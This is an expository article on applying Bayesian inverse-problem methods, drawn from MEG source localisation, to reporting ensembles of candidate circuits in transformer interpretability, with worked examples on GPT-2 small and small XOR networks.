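# Reporting many candidate circuits instead of one: Bayesian inverse-problem methods in neural network interpretability

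## Circuits, inverse problems and Bayes' rule

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Even a network's builders therefore cannot tell from its design what methods it uses. One common form of explanation is the circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for a single behaviour.

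Papers usually present one circuit for a given behaviour, although other circuits may pass the same tests. Neuroscientists face a similar ambiguity in magnetoencephalography (MEG), where they infer brain activity from magnetic fields measured outside the head. One way they handle it is to sample many solutions and report what recurs across them. Applying this method to circuits requires some knowledge of Bayesian statistics and of how researchers find circuits.

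### The computation graph of a transformer

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token's position. Its layers contain attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at a single position. Every component reads the vector and adds its own output to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream:

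vector after a layer = vector before it + outputs of the layer's heads + output of its MLP

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that this sum can be unrolled. The final vector equals the input vector plus one term from each head and each MLP, and each component's input is likewise a sum of the outputs of earlier components. Each term in such a sum can count as a separate connection. This gives a computation graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers propose as the explanation of one behaviour.

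Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. Each head takes three inputs. The query and key determine which positions the head reads from, and the value determines what it copies. Counting the connections into each input separately gives a graph with 32,491 edges. Current commercial models have much larger graphs, but even this one has 2 to the power of 32,491 possible subgraphs, a number with more than 9,700 digits.

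### A running example

The best-known circuit performs indirect object identification. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the network should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured this behaviour by the logit difference, which is the network's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

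Their explanation has 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice. Others use that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name, and the last group, the name mover heads, copies the remaining name to the output.

To test such a claim, one has to ablate the rest of the network, which means replacing the signals of its components or edges with neutral values. Zero can be a poor choice because later components may rely on a signal's usual level, and Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. They instead used each signal's average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that the ablated heads still carried grammatical information but not the information that a name was repeated. When they ablated every head outside the circuit this way, the logit difference fell by 0.46, which left 87% of the full network's performance.

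That percentage is a measure of faithfulness, meaning how closely a circuit, with the rest of the network ablated, reproduces the full network's behaviour. Later work often uses a version that also subtracts a baseline. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, G the full network and ∅ the network with every edge ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full network and 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit. The score can exceed 1, because ablation sometimes removes components that were working against the right answer. It also depends on how one ablates: *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) documents reasonable-looking variations in method that often change it significantly.

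### Scoring and pruning the edges

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand, working backwards from the output. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues described the workflow such studies shared and automated part of it. A researcher picks a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric, decides how finely to divide the network into nodes, then removes whatever the behaviour does not need.

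The last step relies on activation patching. Researchers run the network on a clean prompt and on a corrupted prompt, such as one with different names, and record the internal activations of both runs. They then repeat the clean run with a single activation replaced by its value from the corrupted run. If the output hardly changes, the edge being tested mattered little for this prompt.

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC, starts with the full graph and works from the output towards the input. At each edge it patches in the corrupted signal and measures how far the network's output probabilities move from the original ones. If the discrepancy grows by less than a threshold set by the analyst, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. Conmy and colleagues tested it on the "greater-than" task, in which GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68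 of the roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had identified. Because ACDC tests edges on a graph from which it has already deleted others, the result can depend on the order in which it visits them, and in one of their experiments it did.

Patching is slow because every edge needs its own run of the network. By the count in Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, exact scores require two runs per edge per prompt, or about 65 million runs for GPT-2 small and a thousand prompts. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the measurement with a linear approximation:

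attribution score of an edge = (corrupted signal − clean signal) · (gradient of the metric with respect to that signal)

An edge's score is the product of the size of the change in the signal and the sensitivity of the output to small changes in that signal. Two forward runs and one backward run give the scores of all edges. The analyst averages the scores over the prompts, ranks the edges by absolute size and keeps the top ones.

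The approximation is rough. On a task about completing Python documentation, attribution scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects, and Syed and colleagues concluded that the method overstated those effects about twofold. Yet averaged over three tasks, the method was better than ACDC at recovering the circuits that humans had found. Both results can hold because a ranking can put the right edges near the top even when the individual scores are inaccurate. The

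 second result also depends on treating the human-found circuits as correct, and Syed and colleagues call those circuits imperfect.

A popular later refinement averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. Another family gives each edge an adjustable switch and optimises all the switches together for both fidelity and a small number of open edges. Attribution and switch-optimising methods did best in the benchmark *MIB* (2025), and the software library *CircuitKIT* (2026) includes thirteen discovery algorithms.

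### Why the output is a single circuit

Nearly all of these methods end by selecting a single circuit. According to Rai and colleagues, the usual rule is to keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%. Méloux and colleagues write the procedure as a function that takes the averaged scores and the analyst's settings and returns one subgraph. That function does not record how close the excluded edges came to being included. If the cutoff falls between the 500th and 501st edges, the published circuit includes the first and omits the second, even if their scores are almost equal.

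Averaging also treats every prompt as an instance of the same computation. Rai and colleagues point out that the workflow has no step to check this assumption and no way to return two circuits if the prompts need them. The standard tests do not correct this problem. According to Chen and colleagues, some benchmarks reward agreement with one predefined circuit and others reward the smallest circuit that preserves performance, and both rest on the assumption that there is one right answer. The expectation of a unique explanation may also be partly psychological. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, connect it with a general human preference for coherent accounts.

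High faithfulness does not justify the expectation. Wang and colleagues gave a counterexample in the paper that introduced the running task. Suppose a network runs two separate circuits in parallel and produces the right answer if either one succeeds. Each circuit alone is perfectly faithful, yet neither is the whole explanation. They therefore added a completeness test, which ablates the same components in the circuit and the full network and requires both to respond alike. Their circuit passed when they chose those components at random or by type. But when they searched for damaging choices, they found sets of heads for which the gap between circuit and network reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

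### Forward and inverse problems

Statisticians and physicists distinguish forward problems, which run from causes to effects, from inverse problems, which run from measured effects back to hidden causes. In MEG, the forward problem is to compute the magnetic field that a known current produces, and the inverse problem is to find the current from the field (Roth, 2023, *Biomagnetism*). For circuits, the forward problem is easy to solve by choosing a subgraph, ablating everything else and running the network. The inverse problem is to find which subgraph explains the results of ablation and patching experiments.

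In 1902 the mathematician Jacques Hadamard proposed a standard for well-posed problems. In the modern reading given in *On the well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems* (Latz, 2019), a solution must exist, be unique, and be stable, meaning that it changes only slightly when the data change slightly. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed.

Simple arithmetic shows each failure. If two instruments measure the sum of the same two numbers as 10 and 10.1, no pair of numbers fits both readings. If the only reading is 10, then 3 and 7 fit it, and so do 4 and 6. Stability can fail even when a solution exists and is unique. The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.001y = 2.001 have the solution x = 1, y = 1, but replacing 2.001 with 2.002 changes the solution to x = 0, y = 2.

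Latz proves that noise alone makes a problem ill-posed whenever there are at least two candidates and the noise can take any value, because each candidate then fits the data exactly for some value of the noise. The Bayesian approach represents this ambiguity in the solution by giving a probability for every candidate instead of choosing one. Under mild conditions, these probabilities exist, are unique and vary continuously with the data.

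### Bayes' rule with three candidates

Bayes' rule computes those probabilities:

P(candidate | data) = P(data | candidate) × P(candidate) / P(data)

P(candidate) is the prior, which is how plausible the candidate is before seeing the data. P(data | candidate) is the likelihood, which is the probability of the data if the candidate is correct. The posterior is the product of the two, divided by the sum of these products over all candidates so that the posteriors add up to 1.

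Take a network in which two routes, A and B, might carry the name "Mary" to the output. There are three candidate circuits: A alone, B alone, or both, with either one sufficient. Suppose the analyst favours smaller circuits and gives them prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The analyst then ablates route A, and the network still answers correctly. If A were the only route this would be unlikely, say 0.1, while under the other two candidates it would be likely, say 0.9. (All the numbers are invented.)

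| Candidate | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 7% |
| B alone | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 62% |
| A and B, either sufficient | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 31% |

An analyst who has to name one circuit will name B alone, the most probable candidate. Statisticians call this point estimate the maximum a posteriori estimate. It leaves out route A, even though candidates that include A hold 38% of the posterior probability, compared with 93% for candidates that include B. Now suppose the analyst restores A and ablates B, and the network again answers correctly. The likelihoods for A alone and B alone are exchanged, and the posterior becomes 15% for A alone, 15% for B alone and 69% for the circuit with both routes, which is now the most probable candidate.

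GPT-2 small behaves somewhat like this. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do something else took over the copying.

Bayes' rule divides by a total over all candidates, which nobody can compute when there are 2 to the power of 32,491 of them. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), one of the standard tools that Dashti and Stuart (2013) present in *The Bayesian Approach to Inverse Problems*, avoids this division by using only ratios between candidates. It is a random walk among the candidates. In its simplest form, the computer starts at one candidate, picks another at random and compares their products of prior and likelihood. If the new product is larger, it moves. If the new product is smaller, it moves with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one, and otherwise stays.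 In the three-candidate table, a proposed step from B alone to both routes succeeds half the time (0.18/0.36), and a step from B alone to A alone succeeds one time in nine. In the long run, the walk spends 62% of its time at B alone, 31% at both routes and 7% at A alone, which are their posterior probabilities.

The candidates visited on a long enough walk form a posterior ensemble, a set drawn in proportion to posterior probability. A list of circuits that pass a faithfulness test is only a candidate set, which is weaker because the number of circuits in it that contain a given edge may reflect only the search method.

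### The proposal

The proposal is to treat circuit discovery as a Bayesian inverse problem. An analyst would specify a prior over subgraphs and a likelihood for the results of ablation and patching experiments, draw an ensemble of circuits from the posterior, and report how often each edge appears in it. So far researchers have tried only parts of this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls for confidence sets or posterior distributions over explanations but leaves the Bayesian version to future work. Among working methods, one of the nearest is *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026), which prunes one graph of attribution scores under many settings and records the share of settings in which each edge survives. Parekh compares these shares to Bayesian inclusion probabilities, but they are an approximation at best, because they count settings that an analyst chose and do not weight circuits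 by their probability.

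## How Bayesian MEG source localisation samples many solutions

The currents that MEG detects flow mainly in the dendrites of neurons, the branches that receive signals from other cells. Their magnetic fields are extremely weak. Roth puts the response to a picture at about 0.1 picotesla and the Earth's field at roughly 30 million picotesla. An MEG helmet holds up to a few hundred sensors, which take a new reading about every millisecond. The analyst has only these readings to work out where in the brain the current was flowing at each instant.

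### From currents to sensor readings

The relation between the currents and the readings is linear:

b = Lj + noise

Here b is the list of sensor readings and j is the list of current strengths at every location where a source might be. Each column of the matrix L, called the lead field, holds the readings that a current of unit strength at one location would produce in all the sensors. Analysts compute L from a scan of the subject's head and the laws of electromagnetism. Because magnetic fields add, multiplying L by j gives the readings for any combination of sources.

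L has far more columns than rows. *LSD reconfigures cortical dynamics through faster brain rhythms and increased fractal dimension* (2026) used 20,484 locations. *A general Bayesian treatment for MEG source reconstruction incorporating lead field uncertainty* (López, Penny and colleagues, 2012) used 8,196 possible sources on the surface of the brain and 274 sensors. With 274 equations for 8,196 unknowns, at least 7,922 independent patterns of current produce a reading of exactly zero in every sensor. An analyst can add any of these patterns, at any strength, to a solution without changing the predicted readings, so infinitely many solutions fit the data equally well.

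Adding sensors would remove only some of these patterns, because certain currents produce no magnetic field outside the head. The standard example is a radial dipole, a short current inside a sphere that points directly away from the centre. Roth explains the absence of an external field with Ampère's law, by which the magnetic field summed around a closed loop is proportional to the net current through the loop. The argument uses a circular loop just outside the sphere, centred on the dipole's axis. The dipole drives current through the surrounding tissue, but no current can leave the sphere, so it all flows back inside and the net current through the loop is zero. By symmetry, the field has the same strength all the way round the loop, so it must be zero at every point on it.

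Calculations and experiments with artificial heads show that the result is a good approximation for real heads, which are not spheres. It matters in practice because currents on the crests of the brain's folds may well be radial. Electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp, does detect radial currents.

Other currents produce a field too weak to be of much use. Fine spatial detail in the current contributes so little to the field that a small measurement error causes a large error in the reconstruction. This makes the solution unstable, in addition to the non-uniqueness caused by silent currents.

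### Two methods that return one answer

Dipole fitting deals with the ambiguity by assuming that the activity comes from very few points. The computer adjusts each dipole's location, direction and strength until the predicted readings match the measured ones as closely as possible. A single dipole has far fewer unknowns than there are readings, and the clinical review *Magnetoencephalography (MEG) Augments Semiology in Stereotactic Electroencephalography (SEEG) Evaluations* (2026) still calls this model the workhorse of most source localisation. Several dipoles are harder to fit. The analyst must choose how many to use, and because the field depends non-linearly on location, the search can stop at a fit that is better than any nearby one but not the best overall. Sorrentino, Luria and Aramini (2013), in *Bayesian Multi-Dipole Modeling of a Single Topography in MEG*, add that such searches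 need a careful choice of starting point.

Minimum-norm estimation keeps thousands of locations fixed and solves only for the strengths. It selects the solution with the smallest sum of squared strengths among those that fit. This gives a unique answer without guessing the number of sources, but the criterion is purely mathematical, and the maps tend to smear out compact sources.

Suppose a sensor measures the sum of two sources' strengths and reads 2. The minimum-norm solution gives each source a strength of 1, because 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². A single-dipole fit assigns the full 2 to one source and 0 to the other, though either source would fit equally well. All three solutions match the reading, but neither method reports that the others exist.

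### Two sources and one sensor

The Bayesian treatment of the same example starts from a prior. Let the two strengths, j₁ and j₂, have independent standard normal priors (mean 0, variance 1), and let the sensor noise have variance 0.01. When the prior and the noise are both Gaussian the posterior is Gaussian too, and López and colleagues give its mean and covariance:

posterior mean = QLᵀ(LQLᵀ + R)⁻¹b

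posterior covariance = Q − QLᵀ(LQLᵀ + R)⁻¹LQ

Q is the prior covariance of the sources and R is the covariance of the noise. In this case L is the row (1, 1), so the bracket comes to 1 + 1 + 0.01 = 2.01. Each source has a posterior mean of 2/2.01 = 0.995 and a variance of 1 − 1/2.01, about 0.5025. The covariance between them is −1/2.01, about −0.4975, which means that if one source is stronger the other is almost certainly weaker. The sum and the difference of the two strengths bring out the pattern:

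| Quantity | Prior mean | Prior variance | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| j₁ + j₂ | 0 | 2 | 1.99 | about 0.01 |
| j₁ − j₂ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The reading cut the variance of the sum about two-hundredfold and left the variance of the difference unchanged. Typical draws from this posterior would be (1.0, 1.0), (2.1, −0.1) and (−0.3, 2.3). The individual strengths vary widely, but their sum is close to 2 in every draw. The posterior mean is almost the same as the minimum-norm answer, so the benefit of the Bayesian calculation is that it also gives the spread around that mean.

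Where the data carry no information, the posterior is the same as the prior. If the analyst had given each source a prior variance of 4, the posterior variance of the difference would be 8, while that of the sum would still be about 0.01. A prior belief that neighbouring sources behave alike is more dangerous. With a correlation of 0.9, for instance, the difference has a variance of only 0.2 both before and after the measurement. Someone who looked only at the posterior might conclude that the sensor had shown the two sources to be nearly equal, when the analyst had assumed this in the prior.

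Sampling does not remove this problem. A feature can recur across an ensemble because the data require it or because the prior favoured it. Researchers have to compare the posterior with the prior, or repeat the analysis with a different prior, to find out which. The same ambiguity would arise for two edges in a neural network if no ablation in the data set separated their effects.

### Sampling active regions

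Real MEG data involve thousands of sources instead of two, and researchers usually want to know how many areas were active and where. In *Bayesian Inference Applied to the Electromagnetic Inverse Problem*, Schmidt, George and Wood (1999) tried to answer these questions by sampling many solutions instead of finding a single best one.

A solution specifies the number of active regions and the centre and radius of each. A region consists of all the points of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, that lie within that radius of its centre. In the published examples, a solution could have zero to eight regions with radii of up to 10 mm, and every such set of values had the same prior probability. The possible centres were about 50,000 cubes of tissue, 2 mm on a side, marked from a brain scan. That allows about 20 trillion choices of three centres, even before considering their radii, so nobody could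 check every solution.

A solution of this kind does not include the strength of the currents, which is needed to predict the readings. Schmidt and colleagues therefore added a second prior, for the currents inside active regions. It is Gaussian, with a typical strength of 2 nanoampere-metres at each location. Points within about 7 mm of each other have similar currents, and current directions vary around the perpendicular to the cortical surface with a standard deviation of 30 degrees. The current is zero outside the active regions.

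The next step is to integrate the currents out. The probability of the readings, given a set of regions, is an average over all the currents those regions could carry:

P(readings | regions) = ∫ P(readings | currents) P(currents | regions) d(currents)

Because both factors are Gaussian, the integral has an exact formula, and the computer only has to handle a matrix with one row and one column per sensor. With a single sensor the formula is proportional to

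exp(−½ [b² / (1 + λ) + ln(1 + λ)])

where b is the reading in units of the noise's standard deviation and λ is the variance of the signal that the regions could produce, relative to the variance of the noise. The first term rewards regions that can account for the reading. The second penalises regions that could have produced a very wide range of readings, since they spread their probability thinly. For a reading of 3, regions that produce no signal (λ = 0) score 0.011, regions with λ = 8 score 0.20, and regions with λ = 99 score only 0.096. Averaging over the currents thus guards against explanations that are stronger or more flexible than the data warrant. A score based on the best-fitting current would have no such protection.

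Multiplying this probability by the prior gives the posterior up to a constant, which is enough to sample sets of active regions with MCMC. We can then estimate where activity is likely by counting samples. If 95% of them have the centre of an active region inside a certain patch of cortex, the posterior probability that the patch contains such a centre is about 95%.

### What recurred in three examples

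Schmidt and colleagues used the layout of a real 122-channel MEG system for all their examples. In the first, they simulated the field of one active region with a 5 mm radius, added noise and drew 10,000 samples. The walk took about 600 steps to get from an improbable starting point to the probable solutions, and they kept the last 9,000 samples.

Even the most probable 95% of these solutions differed greatly. They had between one and five active regions, and across all 9,000 samples the regions lay almost everywhere in the marked tissue. Any of the likely solutions could have produced the data, but they all shared a region in the upper, outer part of the right hemisphere. The smallest patch that contained that region's centre in 95% of the samples also contained the true source.

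The samples also gave probabilities for the number and size of the regions. One region was most probable, but two were also quite likely. The second region's location varied between samples, so the data allowed for a second region but did not indicate where it was. Among the samples with exactly one region, radii around 5 mm were likely, and those below 2 mm or above 8 mm were very unlikely. Schmidt and colleagues attributed much of this information about size to their prior assumptions about the location, direction and strength of the current. The two-source example makes this plausible, since a small region with strong currents and a larger one with weak currents can produce similar fields.

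The second simulation had three active regions, with radii of 8, 5 and 3 mm and slightly different current strengths. This time they kept 8,000 of the 10,000 samples. A histogram of the region centres had three peaks, and they expanded a sphere around each peak until it contained a centre in 95% of the samples. The three spheres were consistent with the true locations, and the probable radii agreed well with the true ones. The probability of more than three regions was still significant, but again the extra regions had no consistent location across samples.

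Success in these two simulations is limited evidence for the method, because they used the same spherical head model to generate and analyse the data, and the simulated currents had about the strength and direction that the prior favoured. Schmidt and colleagues also warned against judging a method by whether it recovers the true source, since the other likely solutions could have generated the same readings. They argued that a sound conclusion has to be consistent with the whole range of likely solutions.

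The third example used recordings from a person who looked at small striped discs to the left or right of centre. The visual pathways cross over, so the first response should come from the side of the brain opposite the disc, near a groove at the back called the calcarine fissure. The researchers averaged the responses to 100 presentations and raised the expected current strength from 2 to 8 nanoampere-metres, in line with other measurements. They again drew 10,000 samples for each moment they analysed.

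At 110 milliseconds after the disc appeared, the most probable location of activity was near the calcarine fissure on the side of the brain opposite the disc, for both the left and the right disc. Activity on the same side as the disc, close to the midline, also had a sizeable probability. The most probable number of active regions was two, although only one had a consistent location. By 150 milliseconds the most probable number had risen to five for the left disc and three for the right, and the most probable areas were further forward and to the side. Nobody knew the true sources. The 110-millisecond result agrees with well-established anatomy, but Schmidt and colleagues claimed only general agreement with earlier studies for the 150-millisecond result.

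### The charge that priors are subjective

Critics of Bayesian statistics object that its conclusions depend on priors that the analyst chooses. Schmidt and colleagues accepted this and held that analysts must justify their priors as thoroughly as they can, but argued that every attempt to solve the MEG problem makes comparable assumptions, usually without stating them. Fitting three dipoles assumes that any other number is impossible, and minimum-norm estimation restricts the form of the current. These methods rule alternatives out, whereas a prior can make them less probable while still allowing them. A prior also states the assumption in a form that others can examine and change.

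The reply rebuts the claim that dipole fitting or minimum-norm estimation is free of assumptions, but it does not show that any particular prior is right. The two-source example shows how much the result can depend on the prior. A region with a stated probability of 95% has a 95% chance of containing the true value only if the model and the prior are correct. In simulations, Huseynov, Orabe and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty calibration in Bayesian M/EEG source imaging*, found that the stated probabilities of two Bayesian methods did not match how often their regions contained the true value. One method was too cautious, because its regions contained the true value more often than stated.

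### SESAME: a population of weighted solutions

Huseynov and colleagues also note that researchers still evaluate most MEG and EEG source methods mainly by their single best estimates. SESAME, the Sequential Semi-Analytic Monte Carlo Estimator, is an exception in current use. Luria, Viani and colleagues distribute it as free software and describe it in *The SESAMEEG package* (2024). It developed from the algorithm that Sorrentino and colleagues published in 2013.

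SESAME represents activity as dipoles and treats their number as unknown. Sorrentino and colleagues gave the number of dipoles a Poisson prior with a parameter of about 0.3, which assigns a probability of 74% to no dipoles, 22% to one and 3% to two. They chose a prior that strongly favours few dipoles because dipole models assume there are few, while the likelihood alone tends to favour solutions with many.

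A posterior of this kind can have several separate peaks, and a single random walk may stay near one of them for a long time. SESAME instead moves a whole population of candidates, called particles, from the prior to the posterior by small steps. Each particle consists of a number of sources, a location for each of them and a weight. Viani, Johansen and Sorrentino (2022), in *Cost free hyper-parameter selection/averaging for Bayesian inverse problems*, set out the standard sequence of intermediate distributions:

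distribution at step t ∝ prior × likelihood^α

The exponent α starts at 0, where the distribution is the prior, and rises to 1, where it is the posterior. For Gaussian noise of fixed form, raising the likelihood to the power α has the same effect as dividing the assumed standard deviation of the noise by √α. At α = 0.01, this standard deviation is in effect ten times larger, so even poor candidates fit passably. As α grows, the data count for more and the poor candidates lose weight.

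Each step consists of three operations:

1. **Reweighting.** The algorithm multiplies each particle's weight by the ratio of the new distribution to the old one at that particle. If two particles start with equal weights and have likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2, raising α from 0 to 0.5 multiplies their weights by √0.8 and √0.2. That changes the split from 50:50 to about 67:33, and at α = 1 it becomes 80:20.
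2. **Resampling.** When a few particles hold most of the weight, the algorithm discards those with low weights and duplicates those with high ones.
3. **Perturbation.** It moves sources to nearby locations, or adds or removes a source, and accepts or rejects each change by an MCMC rule. Without this operation the duplicates would remain identical.

The "semi-analytic" in the name refers to a shortcut that Sommariva and Sorrentino introduced in *Sequential Monte Carlo samplers for semilinear inverse problems and application to magnetoencephalography* (2014). Once the number and locations of the sources are fixed, the readings depend linearly on the sources' strengths. With a Gaussian prior on the strengths, their posterior then has an exact formula, as in the two-source example, so only the number and locations need sampling. Schmidt and colleagues had integrated out the currents for the same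 reason.

Adding up the final weights of the particles with two sources gives the probability that there were two sources. The weights also give a map of the probability of a source at each location in the brain. If a one-source model has a probability of 60% and a two-source model 40%, SESAME outputs both solutions, and the user can use other knowledge to choose between them. Luria and colleagues write that they know of no other solver that does this automatically.

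### How the assumed noise level changes the answer

Luria and colleagues demonstrated SESAME on recordings of a person who heard sounds in the left ear. With the default settings, it found two sources with a probability of 100%, one in the right auditory cortex and the other very near the left auditory cortex. Activity in the right source peaked 17 milliseconds before activity in the left. These results agree with earlier studies. The computation took 79 seconds on a laptop.

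They then changed only the assumed standard deviation of the noise, which SESAME by default sets to 20% of the largest reading:

| Assumed noise, as a share of the largest reading | Result |
|---|---|
| 6.5% | Six sources, other numbers negligible |
| 20% (default) | Two sources, 100% |
| 64% | One source about 80%, two sources about 20% |
| 65% | One source, other numbers negligible |

The noise level determines how much mismatch between the predicted and measured fields the analyst will ignore. If it is low, the algorithm adds sources to reproduce small details of the data, and here it split each of the two original sources into about three. If it is high, the stronger source alone fits the data well enough.

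Three of the four runs each gave a different number of sources with near certainty. Rival solutions appeared only where the noise level lay between two regimes, which Luria and colleagues call a borderland. Each probability is correct only if the assumed noise level is correct, so no single run showed the largest uncertainty in this example. The same could happen with any posterior that depends on a setting the analyst fixes in advance.

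A Bayesian analysis can treat the noise level as another unknown and average over it. Viani and colleagues found a way to do this with little computation. They make each intermediate distribution the posterior for a higher noise level, so a single run of the algorithm yields solutions for a range of levels. The run also estimates the evidence for each level, which is the probability of the data at that level, averaged over all candidate solutions. Multiplying the evidence by a prior on the noise level gives weights for combining the solutions. In the semi-analytic version, the exponent α would also distort the prior on the source strengths, so Viani and colleagues scale the noise variance directly.

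They tested the method on 50 simulated data sets, each with two sources, 59 sensors and 8,193 possible locations. It located the sources about as accurately as a sampler that treated the noise level as an ordinary unknown, in much less time. But the simulated noise had a known structure, and only its overall size was uncertain. In real recordings, the noise term also has to account for errors in the lead field, which may not resemble random noise. The 2024 package still depended on a fixed noise level, and Luria and colleagues described removing this dependence as work in progress.

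### Averaging over errors in the lead field

Everything so far has taken L as known, but L depends on where the head is inside the helmet. Analysts estimate the head's position by matching a few reference points on the face and ears to the brain scan, typically with errors of about 5 mm. López and colleagues simulated three sources and found that a displacement of 4 mm and 4 degrees was enough to make a spurious source appear in the middle of the brain.

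They treated the position of the head as unknown, with three coordinates for its location and three for its rotation. At each step of a random walk, they proposed a new head position, recomputed the lead field, solved for the sources and estimated the evidence for that position. They then accepted or rejected the move by the usual MCMC rule. The prior gave equal probability to all positions within a 20 mm range, so the comparison between positions depended only on the evidence.

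This produces a set of plausible head positions. To combine them, the computer picks one at random, draws a set of currents from the posterior for that position, and repeats this 10,000 times. The resulting currents reflect both the noise in the sensors and the uncertainty about the head's position. In a one-dimensional test, the posterior for the strength of a source became slightly wider once the calculation allowed for head movement.

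With three to ten active sources, the method located the head to within about 4 mm from the MEG data alone, even when the noise was as strong as the signal. With fewer than three, it did much worse, presumably because one source can fit the same readings from many head positions. The simulated sources sat exactly at the centres of the patches that the reconstruction method assumed, which is one way the simulations were favourable.

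López and colleagues also tried recordings from one person listening to sounds, without telling the algorithm where the head was. The algorithm still placed the activity in the auditory cortex, and its estimate for the bridge of the nose was about 7 mm from where the usual matching procedure had put it. Some of the random walks went wrong on these data, and the researchers discarded the samples from those walks because the evidence for them was lower.

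The evidence can also help to choose between head models. *SPM* (Zeidman, Ashburner and colleagues, 2025), a review of the software package that López and colleagues used, describes later studies in which models of the cortex received lower evidence the more they were distorted. In principle, one could average over other uncertain parts of L in the same way, such as the conductivity of the skull in EEG. This would be slow, because every proposal requires a new lead field and a new solution. On López and colleagues' computer, the lead field took 30 seconds and the solution 80, so four walks of 300 steps would take about 37 hours if run one after another.

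## Evidence that many different circuits fit one network

MEG data are ambiguous because a few hundred sensors cannot determine thousands of currents. Neural networks have no such shortage of measurements, since an analyst can read every activation and ablate any edge. Only experiments can show whether many circuits can also fit one network. Researchers have tested this by checking every possible circuit in networks of a few neurons, and by repeatedly searching GPT-2 small for circuits that differ from those already found.

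### Checking every candidate in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained small multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and exhaustively enumerated the candidate explanations. They examined two strategies. In "where-then-what", researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what its parts compute. In "what-then-where", they start with an algorithm that could produce the behaviour and look for places in the network that carry the algorithm's intermediate steps.

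The analyst tests a circuit by measuring its circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the network give different outputs. To test an algorithm, the analyst patches an internal value from one input into the network's run on another and makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

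A small invented network shows how several explanations can pass these tests. It has four hidden neurons, each either on or off. The output neuron adds up the weights of the neurons that are on and returns 1 if the total exceeds 0.5.

| Hidden neuron | On when | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | only the first input is 1 | +2 |
| B | only the second input is 1 | +2 |
| C | at least one input is 1 | +1 |
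| D | both inputs are 1 | −2 |

The full network computes XOR, and so do five smaller circuits obtained by setting the other hidden neurons to zero: AB, ABD, CD, ACD and BCD. All five have zero circuit error. The two smallest, AB and CD, are the same size, share no neurons and compute XOR differently. AB checks for "only the first or only the second", while CD checks for "at least one but not both".

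Even a single circuit can have several interpretations. In circuit CD, the output neuron could be computing "C and not D" or "exactly one of C and D". These differ only when C is off and D is on, which none of the four inputs produces. Forcing the neurons into that state gives an output of 0, as "C and not D" predicts.

The other strategy has a similar problem. Suppose the network contained only C and D. An algorithm whose one intermediate step is "at least one input is 1" matches the network on every swap of C's value, while an algorithm whose one step is "both inputs are 1" matches it on every swap of D's value. If a later layer copied C, the step "at least one input is 1" could be assigned to either C or the copy.

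Méloux and colleagues found all four kinds of non-uniqueness in trained networks: several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, one circuit had several interpretations, several algorithms aligned with one network, and one algorithm aligned with several places in a network. These networks were tiny, but that also means an incomplete search cannot explain the result.

### Whether size or stricter tests can settle it

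One response is to prefer the smallest circuit, but "smallest" can mean several things. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example of a three-component circuit where removing any one component breaks it, but removing a particular two together leaves a single component that works. This circuit is locally minimal but not the smallest. A method that tests one edge at a time, as ACDC does, can miss the smaller solution.

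Several circuits may also tie for smallest, as AB and CD do. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) explains how ties arise by describing circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its incoming edges, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums their effects. A smallest faithful circuit therefore includes every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but just one edge, which can be any of them, from each OR gate. Ten independent OR gates with two edges each would produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 smallest faithful circuits.

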